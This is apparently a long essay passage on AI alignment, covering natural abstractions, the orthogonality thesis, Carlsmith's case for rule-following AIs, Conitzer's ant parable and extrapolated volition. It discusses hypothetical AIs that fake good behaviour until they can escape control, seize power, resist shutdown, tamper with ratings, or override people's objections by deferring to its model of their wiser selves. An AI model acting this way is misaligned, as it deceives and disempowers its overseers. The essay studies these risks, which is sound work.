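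That is a fair answer to the grid game, since a player who had to be good at both versions would need both sets of concepts. It also fits the navigators, whose methods outsiders eventually learned to describe. It works less well when even the best summary is too big for a mind to hold. A commenter observed that what the mind then leaves out will depend on what it cares about. A cyclist and a sewer engineer want different maps of the same city. An AI with no interest in grief might keep only enough detail about it to predict what mourners would buy.

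Maxwell doubts that there is one natural set of concepts, partly because rival schools of scientists describe the same things differently. But he suggests that there may be a manageable number of useful concepts, and that an AI that learned enough of them would probably have ours among them. Researchers would then need a reliable way to identify ours.

### Whether values are natural

One commenter on Wentworth's essay doubted that "justice" was as natural a concept as "trees". Human ideas of justice seem to depend on social instincts, which evolution shaped through a long series of accidents. And many moralities might each serve a society well enough, with no fact about the world to favour one of them.

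AISafety.info suggests that some of the concepts a moral outlook builds on may be natural abstractions, though it accepts that a particular outlook, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be one. Two people who disagree about when it is right to break a promise can still agree about what a promise is.

A researcher known as davidad is more hopeful. In *Dialogue* (2026), a debate about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, he says that leading language models grasped one somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way for a model to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent. His opponent answers that neither humans nor models have found such an abstraction. He argues that anyone who had found it should be able to say what to do about embryo selection, or how someone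 with power over everyone else should act, but that language models give contradictory answers depending on how the question is asked.

Davidad agrees that models still often try to deceive their users, but says he regained his confidence by talking to them about the question. These conversations are weak evidence, because developers train models to discuss ethics thoughtfully and a model can pick up a person's views during a long conversation.

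An AI could take human values into account even if there were no natural abstraction of good, because what people value is a fact about people. The argument about dogs seems to apply here, since two large random samples of people would give much the same picture of what humans want. An AI that could explain what the samples had in common would have that information. But the picture would include deep disagreements, such as those over embryo selection, and the AI or its makers would still have to decide what to do about them.

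### Beyond human level

Minds might share more concepts as they approach human level, then fewer as they surpass it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses a chart by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah to suggest that weak systems have confused concepts, systems near human level have concepts that people recognize, and more capable systems develop alien ones. According to the essay, this would happen mainly with theoretical concepts. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' account of matter, but our concept of a dog has hardly changed, perhaps because there is no better way to recognize dogs. The essay also notes that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that we may lack other concepts that would seem just as basic to a superintelligence.

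But a new concept need not replace old ones. People who learned about zero could still count to three. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives a more general reason to expect old concepts to survive. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory fully explains how they are related, then the new theory must contain the information in the old theory's natural latents. For example, general relativity still yields Newton's law of gravity where that law worked. An AI with better theories could therefore recover many human concepts, enough to understand what people cared about, even if people could not recover the AI's concepts and check its reasoning.

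*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that minds often arrive at the same concepts but warns that the agreement may be fragile. It compares this to the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which developed similar bodies because both had to swim fast. But that shape depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, look quite different.

Image classifiers show how agreement between human and machine concepts can break down. A person and a classifier will both call an ordinary picture of an apple an apple, but someone who searches for the right changes to the picture can make the classifier report a toaster while the person still sees an apple. Fort and colleagues, whose work the essay describes, trained classifiers to give consistent answers when they saw the same image at several resolutions. The changes that fooled these classifiers made sense to people too. Turning an elephant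 into a dinosaur, for example, involved colouring it green and adding spikes.

The essay warns that an AI's concept of goodness could resemble the first kind of classifier's concept of an apple, matching ours in ordinary cases but failing once the AI pursued it hard enough. One defender of natural abstractions replied that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to nearly every mind. He expects even minds with different senses to share many concepts, but guesses that "good" is not one of them. The classifiers are somewhat encouraging, since a change in training brought their concepts much closer to ours. But people could easily see that the apple was not a toaster, and they may find it harder to judge a superhuman AI's idea of a good outcome.

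## The case that motivation decides, not concepts

An AI could share our concept of a good outcome in every detail and still aim at something else. Researchers who take the third position therefore think shared concepts matter less to an AI's behavior than they seem to. They think an AI may understand people perfectly but give their wishes no weight, and that an AI with rather strange concepts may still behave safely. The first claim is about human perspectives that an AI *disregards*. The second is mainly about perspectives that it *misrepresents*, and whether misrepresenting them has to lead to disaster.

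### Intelligence and goals

If someone reversed the scoring in a chess program, it would still look as many moves ahead and distinguish strong positions from weak ones as well as before, but it would choose moves that led to weak positions and a loss.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A highly intelligent AI might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

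Bostrom argues that an extremely intelligent AI might still act cruelly, though many people suspect that such a mind would see that cruelty is wrong and so avoid it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. This supports Bostrom's argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do move people by themselves, an AI might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

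Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains normally unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than a pinprick next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, an AI could plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to grasp moral facts, if there are any.

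This defence works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. The defence leaves open whether the training that produces a great planner also tends to produce some moral understanding. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist. His examples include both physically possible agents and AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run.

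Both philosophers are arguing about what is possible, which is little evidence of what developers are likely to build. Bostrom expected that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Language models have made that less obvious. Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in its training, so these concepts are available when later training shapes its motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Carlsmith thinks this difference makes human concepts more likely to structure what AIs want, though an AI can still know what honesty is without wanting to be honest.

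### The genie who knows

Rob Bensinger's *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) argues that a superintelligent AI would know what someone meant by a request, probably better than the person who made it, but would act on that knowledge only if its existing goals gave it a reason to. Bensinger is replying to the argument that AI safety should be easy because an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and an AI that does understand it will do as it is told.

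Bensinger argues that it is hard to give an AI the goal of doing what people mean, because its programmers must choose the goal before the AI can understand what they mean. He imagines them writing a fairly simple AI that then improves itself until it is superintelligent. They might tell it to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what friendliness is, but they would have to write even that instruction as criteria a simple program could apply. If the criteria were slightly wrong, the superintelligence would keep following them even after it recognized the mistake.

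Old charities can have a similar problem. Suppose a man leaves his fortune to a trust for the widows of the town's whalers. A century later, the trustees know that he wanted to help the poor and that the town no longer has any whalers. If the deed gives them no power to change its terms, they can't use what they know about his wishes to help anyone.

Language models have partly reversed this order. They learn a great deal about what people mean before post-training turns them into assistants, so developers don't have to define friendliness for a system that has no concept of it. But developers still have to make the model act on the right concept, and many different motives can produce the same good behaviour in training.

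People also can't simply use an AI's understanding of human values as their own. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* contrasts such an AI with a function that people could use to find the value of any outcome and could connect to a program that searches for the best plan. An AI that merely understood human values might lie or say nothing when people asked it to judge an outcome.

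### Predicting a rating and caring about it

An AI that has to predict people will probably represent what they value, as commenters on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* pointed out. A capable AI's picture of the world will therefore usually include human values, but perhaps only as facts about people, like their heights and shopping habits.

Let *H*(*x*) be the rating people would give an outcome *x*, and let *Ĥ*(*x*) be the AI's prediction of that rating. Training for accuracy pushes *Ĥ* towards *H*, but the AI picks the outcome with the highest *U*(*x*), which measures how well *x* serves its own goals. Making *Ĥ* more accurate does not make *U* depend on it. The AI has regard for people only if a better rating raises *U* apart from anything the AI gains by pleasing them.

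Suppose an AI manages a block of flats for profit and has to choose how warm to keep them. It predicts the tenants' ratings perfectly and also predicts that, at the coldest setting, enough tenants would move out to cost £25,000 in rent.

| Setting | Tenants' rating | Fuel saved | Profit if tenants can leave | Profit if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 9 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
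| Cool | 5 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Cold | 2 | £40,000 | £15,000 | £40,000 |

The AI chooses the cool setting, so the tenants' wishes have made a difference. Then a housing shortage leaves the tenants with nowhere to go, and the AI switches to the cold setting, though it predicts how they feel as accurately as before. Suppose a second AI counts each rating point as worth £6,000 in itself. It scores the warm setting at £64,000, cool at £60,000 and cold at £27,000. After the shortage, the score for cold rises to £52,000, and the AI still keeps the flats warm.

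The two AIs differ in how they respond when displeasing people no longer has bad consequences for them, so a test could vary those consequences while keeping the displeasure the same. The test would work only if the AI did not suspect it was being tested. Even the second AI might not be a good landlord, because if it wanted only high ratings, it could tamper with the thermometers. To be a good landlord, it would need to care how the tenants would rate the flats if they knew the facts.

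### Listening without caring

The first landlord shows that an AI with no regard for people may still take their views into account for a time. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals intact, because these help with almost any final goal. Cooperating with people could be useful in the same way while they run the power stations and can switch the AI off. The AI would also have reason to ask people what they will put up with, since asking is often quicker than working it out.

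A small calculation shows how this reason fades. Suppose an AI would gain *g* from a plan that people object to. If it goes ahead, people have a chance *p* of making it pay a penalty *L*. An AI with no regard for people drops the plan only if

*p* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose an AI would gain 10 from a plan but lose 100 if people penalized it. If people have a 50% chance of imposing the penalty, the expected penalty is 50 and the AI drops the plan. If the AI becomes capable enough to cut that chance to 5%, the expected penalty falls to 5 and it goes ahead, even though its goals are the same and it has learned nothing new about people.

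If the AI does have some regard for people and gives the harm to them a weight of 8, the total weight against the plan is 13, and it still drops the plan. The 8 does not shrink as people get weaker. But a more powerful AI may find plans that gain it more, and if the gain rises to 20, a weight of 8 no longer stops it. So its regard for people has to be strong enough to outweigh whatever it could gain by ignoring them.

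Trade may not give people lasting protection either. In economic theory, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because that party's time is limited. But this assumes that the stronger party cannot simply take what it wants, and it does not guarantee the weaker party a price it can live on. An AI with its own robots and power stations might find human labour worth less than the land and energy that people use.

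Bostrom describes how a selfish reason could lead to a lasting commitment. An agent that misses out on good deals because its partners do not trust it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them verify the change. It would then keep its promises even when it no longer needed those partners. But if people could not read an AI's goals, the AI would gain little by actually adopting this one, because pretending convincingly would earn the same trust. Other AIs might be able to check one another's goals and make binding deals that left people out.

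Good behaviour from a weak AI is therefore poor evidence that it cares about human perspectives. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives the example of an AI that only wants reward. The commenter says nobody should be surprised if it works well while it cannot escape human control, or if it stops once it can.

### Rules instead of outcomes

The argument so far has been that good concepts are not enough. In an essay published in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that an AI may not need especially human concepts to be safe. He calls motives human-like if they are built from human concepts, however odd the motives themselves may be. An AI that wanted to maximize paperclips, as we understand paperclips, would count.

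Carlsmith criticizes an argument he finds in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that the world such an AI would like best would be worthless to us, and that a superintelligent one could take over and create it. Carlsmith is unsure about the first step, partly because models have so far behaved fairly well in situations that differ somewhat from their training. He thinks that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task. Still, he considers it plausible that the models' motives are alien, and asks what would follow.

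Carlsmith grants that it would be disastrous to let a slightly wrong set of values shape the whole future. An AI that people could trust with that job, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, would need exactly the right values. But Carlsmith thinks nobody should try to build one. Even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take control, since it could do more good that way than by leaving matters to quarrelling humans. People would then be well looked after but not consulted, like the father whose children chose his care home.

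Carlsmith would rather have an AI that follows instructions without going rogue. He counts resisting shutdown, resisting changes to its values and seizing power as going rogue, and wants the AI to reject such actions the way an honest person rejects lying. An honest person will refuse to lie today even if her refusal leads her to tell five lies next week, because she isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells over her lifetime. An AI that treated instructions similarly would let people switch it off, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards.

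People will also want AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making a company profitable over ten years. Carlsmith's ideal AI would do this because someone had asked it to, and would stop if the instructions changed. It would not need a lasting desire of its own for the company to prosper.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues looked for a coherent formula for an AI that would accept shutdown and did not find one. Carlsmith suspects that they assumed too much by focusing on agents that maximize a single fixed measure of how well the whole of history goes. A person who refuses to lie does not fit that description. Yudkowsky has argued that advanced agents will be pushed towards maximizing such a measure, because inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink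 she started with. Carlsmith replies that a person can refuse to lie every day and still have consistent preferences on any given day. The losses from being inconsistent over time may also be small, since people who want to get ahead usually gain more from a class in public speaking than from making their preferences consistent.

He takes a more practical version of the worry seriously. An AI told to make money within the law will make less than one that breaks the law and gets away with it, so the harder the AI pursues profit, the stronger its incentive to break the law.

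### How much error an AI's rules can tolerate

Image classifiers are Carlsmith's main example of alien but usable concepts. They can still misclassify doctored pictures, like the apple labeled a toaster, but they classify many new photographs well enough to be useful. Carlsmith compares picking a picture that contains a cat with picking an action that fits a sensible reading of some instructions. If training on correct examples generalizes well to new cases in the first task, he sees no obvious reason it should not in the second, provided the AI is not deceiving its testers.

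He makes the same point about motives by inventing a concept called "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. Suppose an honest AI is safe because it refuses to lie to gain power. An AI that cared about schmonesty might be just as safe, if schmonesty also matched honesty in the dangerous situations the AI actually met. People's concepts of honesty also differ in some cases. Two friends may disagree about whether it is dishonest to praise a bad wedding speech and still trust each other with their savings.

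In Carlsmith's view, the pessimists' argument has a gap. An AI with alien motives will behave strangely in some situations, but it would cause a catastrophe only if it sought power in situations where it could do great harm. An AI that began answering every question in verse in an unfamiliar situation would be a nuisance, but its owners could switch it off.

Carlsmith also thinks that small errors in an AI's concepts matter less when it uses them to rule actions out than when it tries to maximize something. A classifier may sort new cat photographs correctly even if the possible image it would rate as most catlike is very odd. He hopes that an AI's rules would filter out rogue actions, leaving it to choose among the rest on other grounds. Even if the AI did look for the action that best fit its own slightly different concept of honesty, the result might be peculiar, but there is no general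 reason for it to involve taking over the world. An AI that wants to maximize some long-term outcome does have a reason to take over, since power helps with almost any outcome.

The comparison with classifiers is weakest when an AI searches hard for plans. A planner that considers millions of ways to make money will find some that pass its filter only because the filter is faulty, and those may be among the most profitable. Such a plan is more like a picture doctored to fool a classifier than an ordinary photograph. Carlsmith partly answers this by arguing that the AI's desire for profit would itself come from its desire to follow instructions. If a strange situation distorted that desire, the AI might also pursue profit less effectively, and so become less useful without becoming dangerous. That seems possible, but the two desires would not necessarily weaken together.

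The acceptable error rate is also far lower than for photographs, as Carlsmith says himself. Suppose an AI gets 10,000 real opportunities to go rogue and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that it goes rogue at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Whether one failure would be a catastrophe depends on what the AI is capable of. Carlsmith expects that if a few copies of a moderately capable AI went rogue, people could use the others to help contain them. That would work if the copies failed independently, but copies of one model share the same quirks, so a situation that misled one could mislead them all.

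### How the rules could fail

Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing a long-term goal may look for the most direct route that its scruples allow. If it refuses to lie, it may find a way to take power by telling only the truth, and if more actions are forbidden, it may just find one that isn't. He notes that human concepts would not solve this problem, because an AI with a perfectly human conscience could still find a way to take over that its conscience allowed, if it had enough options.

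The rules also need the right weight. An AI that cares only a little about honesty may lie to gain world power. One that cares about nothing else may become so afraid of saying something false that it is useless. And an AI that never lies might build a second AI that does, unless its rule against lying also covers what it builds.

Carlsmith's answer relies partly on limiting what an AI can do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting more power is different from deciding to seize it. The AI would also weigh the risk of failure, its aversion to the methods involved, and how content it was with its permitted options. A slight wish for more would lead it to take over only if it had almost no reason not to, as might be true of a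 superintelligence. For less capable AIs, people may be able to block enough ways of seizing power that modest scruples are sufficient. His plan therefore relies partly on the AI's fear of failure, which fades as the AI grows stronger. This is one reason he is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability.

Carlsmith also concedes that alien motives make safety harder to establish. If an AI recognized cats exactly as people do, we could predict its mistakes by considering our own. With an alien concept we have to rely on tests, and no test can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world. People may eventually have to give some AI its first such chance and hope that its good behaviour in tests carries over. To make that step as small as possible, Carlsmith would have developers increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then study it at that level before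 giving it more freedom.

Such study is worth little if the AI is faking. The comparison with classifiers doesn't help here, because classifiers don't pretend to recognize cats to gain people's trust. An AI might start faking if one of its alien drives became a long-term ambition, since it would then have a reason to hide that ambition. Carlsmith is very worried about this. When he wrote, he had not seen models reason that they were alien to humans and should therefore scheme against them, but he warned that this could change quickly.

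A commenter on the essay doubts that current training would give an AI deeply held scruples. People often keep to their principles because they want to think well of themselves, but the commenter expects developers to reward AIs mostly for results. The rules would then be superficial, and the AI's planner would treat them, and any order to stop, as obstacles. The commenter would prefer to make keeping people in charge the AI's main goal, so that the planner worked for the rule instead of against it. But the AI's main motive would then again be to achieve an outcome, and the planner would optimize for a flawed idea of "in charge" as it would for any other goal.

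Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that AIs with alien motives would be catastrophic, though he does not claim to have shown that they would be safe. He would like to see a proper argument about how easily an AI's willingness to accept correction would break down. It still seems "extremely dangerous" to him to rely on AIs that are smarter than people, and that have strange drives nobody understands, to turn down chances to gain power over us. He thinks this might work, but that people should try very hard not to bet on it. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability, if they follow instructions about as reliably as the models of 2025 did, could help researchers find a way to make later systems less alien, or a different way to build them, before anyone has to trust a superintelligence with alien motives.

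## The case that even a well-meaning AI could outgrow human viewpoints

Carlsmith would like AIs that follow instructions and let people stop them. Conitzer supposes somebody builds one and asks what people would tell it to do. An AI far more intelligent than humans would probably have options no human could have thought of, and he thinks human concepts would be "an awkward fit at best" for those options. He can't give an example, because any option he could describe would be one a human had thought of. So he imagines that ants once found a way to align humans with their interests, and writes short fictional memoirs by the humans who served them.

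### What the ants could ask for

Conitzer uses "aligned" to mean that the humans do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ant colonies and rush to spear any anteater that comes near. Then the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have never developed a theory of infectious disease, because no ant could have wanted one, so they have no idea what to do. They keep building bridges while the colonies collapse, and feel that they are doing their jobs well.

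The later memoirs change the rules, and something different goes wrong each time. When humans are allowed to act as they like and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants couldn't understand an anteater farm even if someone tried to explain it. When humans are allowed to study in their spare time but their work stays the same, they identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. When they are allowed only to pass on information, they can tell the ants where to find food, but not what a fungus is. When they are allowed to take only actions that an ant would recognize, they steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die anyway.

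In another memoir, the humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. For the ants' sake, they fill Mars with laboratories and work on moving the Earth to safety as the sun ages, though the ants don't know what a planet is. These ants are safe, but they can never live anywhere else, even if they would have liked to, because that would take a slightly different kind of ant hill.

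Conitzer assumes that this kind of alignment is technically possible, that the AI would want to follow its instructions, and that people don't merge with machines or re-engineer their brains. He doesn't ask whether it would be right to make an AI serve humans if its own welfare mattered, and he mostly ignores the danger that it would take instructions too literally.

The fungus is a less serious problem for humans than for ants. A patient can take an antibiotic without knowing biochemistry, because she knows she wants to get better and can tell whether she has. People could likewise ask an AI for results and leave the methods to it. But as the anteater farms show, they would have to rule out terrible methods they couldn't picture. And some options would change people's lives so much that they couldn't judge the results either. The ants in the last memoir travel at nearly the speed of light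 so that they can watch other colonies develop faster, which would neither satisfy nor frustrate any wish an ant has ever had.

Conitzer doubts that people will always be able to weigh in usefully on AI's decisions, even with enough effort and help. He argues that we are unlikely to be close to the limit of intelligence already, since humans appeared only recently, and that after a century of quantum physics we still have little intuitive grasp of it. The quantum example seems weaker than he suggests, because people who can't picture the theory can still decide whether they want the lasers and scanners that depend on it. He also accepts that many researchers may be working on more modest systems, for which instructions would still make sense.

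### Why asking stops working

Suppose a surgeon asks a four-year-old with appendicitis for permission to operate. "Would you like to go to sleep while we make your tummy better?" will probably get a yes, and "May we cut your tummy open?" will get a no. Both descriptions are true, but the child can't combine them, so the surgeon's choice of words determines the answer. Even an honest AI would be in the surgeon's position if it had an option that people couldn't understand. It could try many true descriptions, but if the answers conflicted, it would learn only that people had no settled view.

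The surgeon would ask the child's parents, who can understand the surgeon's reasons. Humanity has nobody who can understand the AI's reasons and speak for it in the same way. The AI could instead try to work out what people would say if they understood its reasons, much as the parents might consider what their daughter would want if she were older.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned this idea into a plan for a superintelligent AI. He imagined a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured further together.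 The AI would act where these wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky distinguishes volitions by how far they are from what a person currently thinks. A volition is short-distance if Fred would readily agree once someone explained it, and medium-distance if he would need a long education first. The Fred of today would find a long-distance volition "blankly incomprehensible". Yudkowsky warns against going beyond short distances when helping a friend, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of running their lives. If Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks an AI needs different precautions, since it wouldn't be helping Fred if it warned him that his wish would kill him and then granted it.

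When the AI's account of what Fred would want stays close to what he wants now, he can check it. He can open box B and see the diamond. But suppose the AI reports that a much wiser Fred would want his village turned into something that the real Fred can't make sense of. If he objects, the AI can reply that it would expect this from someone who doesn't yet understand. It then treats his objection as one more fact to explain, so he can no longer correct its mistakes about him. The AI is now deferring to its model of Fred instead of to Fred himself, even if it only wants to help him.

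That model also depends on what the AI teaches its imaginary Fred, in what order, and which of his traits it strengthens. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. But somebody has to choose the starting definition, and the real Fred may never hear about the alternatives.

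Doctors sometimes face a milder form of this problem. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) describes Mr. R., who is paralysed in a riding accident and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the trauma has distorted his judgment and wants to refuse. Ben-Moshe argues that overriding someone for the sake of his ideal self is easier to justify if he could come to accept that self's authority by deliberating from his current views, and not merely through something like a hammer blow to the head.

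Mr. R. might well pass this test, but people considering an AI's strangest options might not. If the AI had to rebuild someone's mind before she could follow its reasons, it would be hard to say whether it had persuaded her or replaced her with a different person. Conitzer doubts that it makes sense to ask what the ants would want in such cases, because they would have to be different creatures to understand the question. The council that interprets their wishes might simply decide to maximize their pleasure minus their pain, but that would be the council's idea of what is good for ants.

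Yudkowsky's plan includes safeguards. An AI would need much stronger grounds for doing something on behalf of people's distant future selves than for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would shut down or call a programmer. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI acted. He thought of the scheme as a starting point, from which humanity could choose something else and eventually cast its own votes.

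LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main objections, that the plan would be extremely hard to carry out and that human values may not converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement, answers the second by having the AI leave alone whatever people would still disagree about. The AI would stop anything from turning people into paperclips but let them choose their own pizza toppings. However, leaving people alone sometimes means taking a side. If people disagreed about whether parents may redesign their children's minds, an AI that did not intervene would be letting the parents go ahead.

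The rule for combining people's wishes can also go badly wrong. Suppose that representatives of different views bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, one person picked at random gets to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what could happen if 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Say that the other 99% would create a heaven worth 1 to each other, and that hell is worth −100. For them, the expected value of failing to agree is

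0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than getting nothing, so the 99% would hand over the entire future to avoid it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the rule. An AI following the rule could know everyone's wishes perfectly and still produce a disaster.

### Whether human norms should prevail

Conitzer thinks a lot depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligent AI is more likely than we are to discover them, and people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he asks whether we would accept the answer if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

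Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that it may be wrong to insist on human norms whatever the consequences. He thinks humans probably share the cosmos with far more powerful beings, which he calls the cosmic host. They might be advanced civilizations elsewhere in an infinite universe, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. These beings may have worked out norms for getting along, either by dealing with each other directly or by predicting each other's choices from afar.

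Bostrom suggests several possible reasons to respect these norms. The host might be able to affect our interests. We might also owe it some consideration, as a passenger in a sleeping compartment does to companions who have all asked to keep the window open. And if there are moral truths, he sees no reason to expect our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, to be better at finding them than beings who surpass us in nearly every other kind of knowledge. He concludes that we would have reason to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates and doesn't push its own goals too hard. How much weight human wishes got would then depend on the cosmic order. Bostrom mentions one vote per person, per civilization or even per joule of free energy as possible schemes, and says we shouldn't insist on the one we like best.

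Bostrom hedges all of this heavily. The manuscript is a draft, most of its claims contain a "may" or a "might", and he says he hasn't tried to cover every relevant consideration. The members of the host might be in conflict and share no norms, and any norms they do share may let each civilization use part of its resources as it pleases. He also thinks humans could be content with fairly little, since we would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred.

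Unlike the passengers in the sleeping compartment, the cosmic host hasn't told anyone what it wants. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out the host's norms, so people would have to trust its account of them. A sincere AI could be mistaken, and a dishonest one could claim the host's approval for anything. Human guesses about the host deserve suspicion too. Bostrom tentatively infers that it would dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence, a conclusion that serves the interests of anyone already trying to build it. His case for humility is stronger than his case for deference. People have been wrong about morality before and would be foolish to ignore a wiser mind, but that doesn't give the wiser mind a right to decide for them.

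### Being owed a say

The philosopher David Estlund defends this distinction in a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, about giving extra votes to people who understand economics. Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to argue that someone should rule because he is right. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. If being right were enough, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule by deciding whether Catholicism was true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken about other things, could accept the claim to expertise.

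Estlund's objection applies even to an AI that really does know best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* explains that he denies that people who know the true answers to political questions should therefore rule. His case doesn't depend on denying that such answers exist, or that only a few people know them. Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test of general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

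Caplan has a point when people can tell who knows best. Passengers don't vote on how to land the plane, but they choose where to fly and can find out how often the airline's planes crash. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses a theory of Joseph Raz's that fits this case. Raz holds that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They needn't understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record for themselves. Rost notes that they might be unable to do even that with a superintelligence.

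Rost applies six tests to a superintelligent AI that has governing authority within set limits, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures by keeping the AI's powers from spreading and making sure society could cope if it broke down. The other two seem harder to fix. People couldn't follow the reasons for the AI's decisions, and they would live under its domination. Rost takes the idea of domination from Philip Pettit, who holds that people aren't free if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Rost thinks these problems call for new political theory.

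People may still be able to refuse things they don't understand. Rost holds that they should be able to override or dissolve an AI's authority without needing abilities greater than their own. This would give them a real say, but they might turn down something they need, such as their own equivalent of the antifungal, just as the four-year-old might refuse the operation and die.

Yudkowsky raises a similar worry about his Last Judge. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have tried to prevent it out of horror at interracial marriage. But the America of 1800 kept most of its people from voting and enslaved many of them. The country improved partly because those people won a say in how it was run, so nobody had to predict what they would have wanted.

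### The comparison with animals

Humans already make decisions for creatures that understand far less than they do. *IABIED Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats our effect on the world as proof of what greater intelligence can do. We built roads, farms and cities without any other animal's agreement. Even people who care about animals don't necessarily give them a say. Many owners who love their cats have them neutered, partly for the cats' own health. The owners may be right, but they make a major decision about the cat's life without the cat ever agreeing to it or knowing about it.

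The comparison is weak evidence of how an AI would treat people, because humans treat animals in different ways. The same person may pamper a cat and eat a battery-farmed chicken, although she knows both can suffer. The difference comes from what she cares about, and an AI's motives might not resemble hers.

Cats also did not build us or choose what we learned, whereas developers train an AI on human writing and can try to shape what it wants. Conitzer admits that the ants in his story differ from us in this way, but says it doesn't matter for his purpose. He is right that building an AI wouldn't give people the concepts to understand all its options, but it could still let them decide what the AI should do when they don't understand those options.

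People can also state their views and argue with each other about what they owe to those who understand less. If a creature earns a say by being able to give and answer reasons, we don't lose ours when something cleverer exists. An AI might require more than that and regard our arguments much as we regard a cat's miaowing, but it would have to ignore a great deal of plain speech to do so. Unlike cats or Conitzer's ants, people can give instructions even about choices they don't understand, such as to put off anything irreversible until they have had longer to think.

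## Whether AI concepts move away from human ones

Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI's concepts differing from ours where it matters, while Wentworth's hopes depend on them staying close. Both are mainly thinking of systems that don't exist yet, but researchers can already measure how closely the concepts of existing models match each other and those of people. They can also look for concepts that a model has and people lack, and try to teach them to someone.

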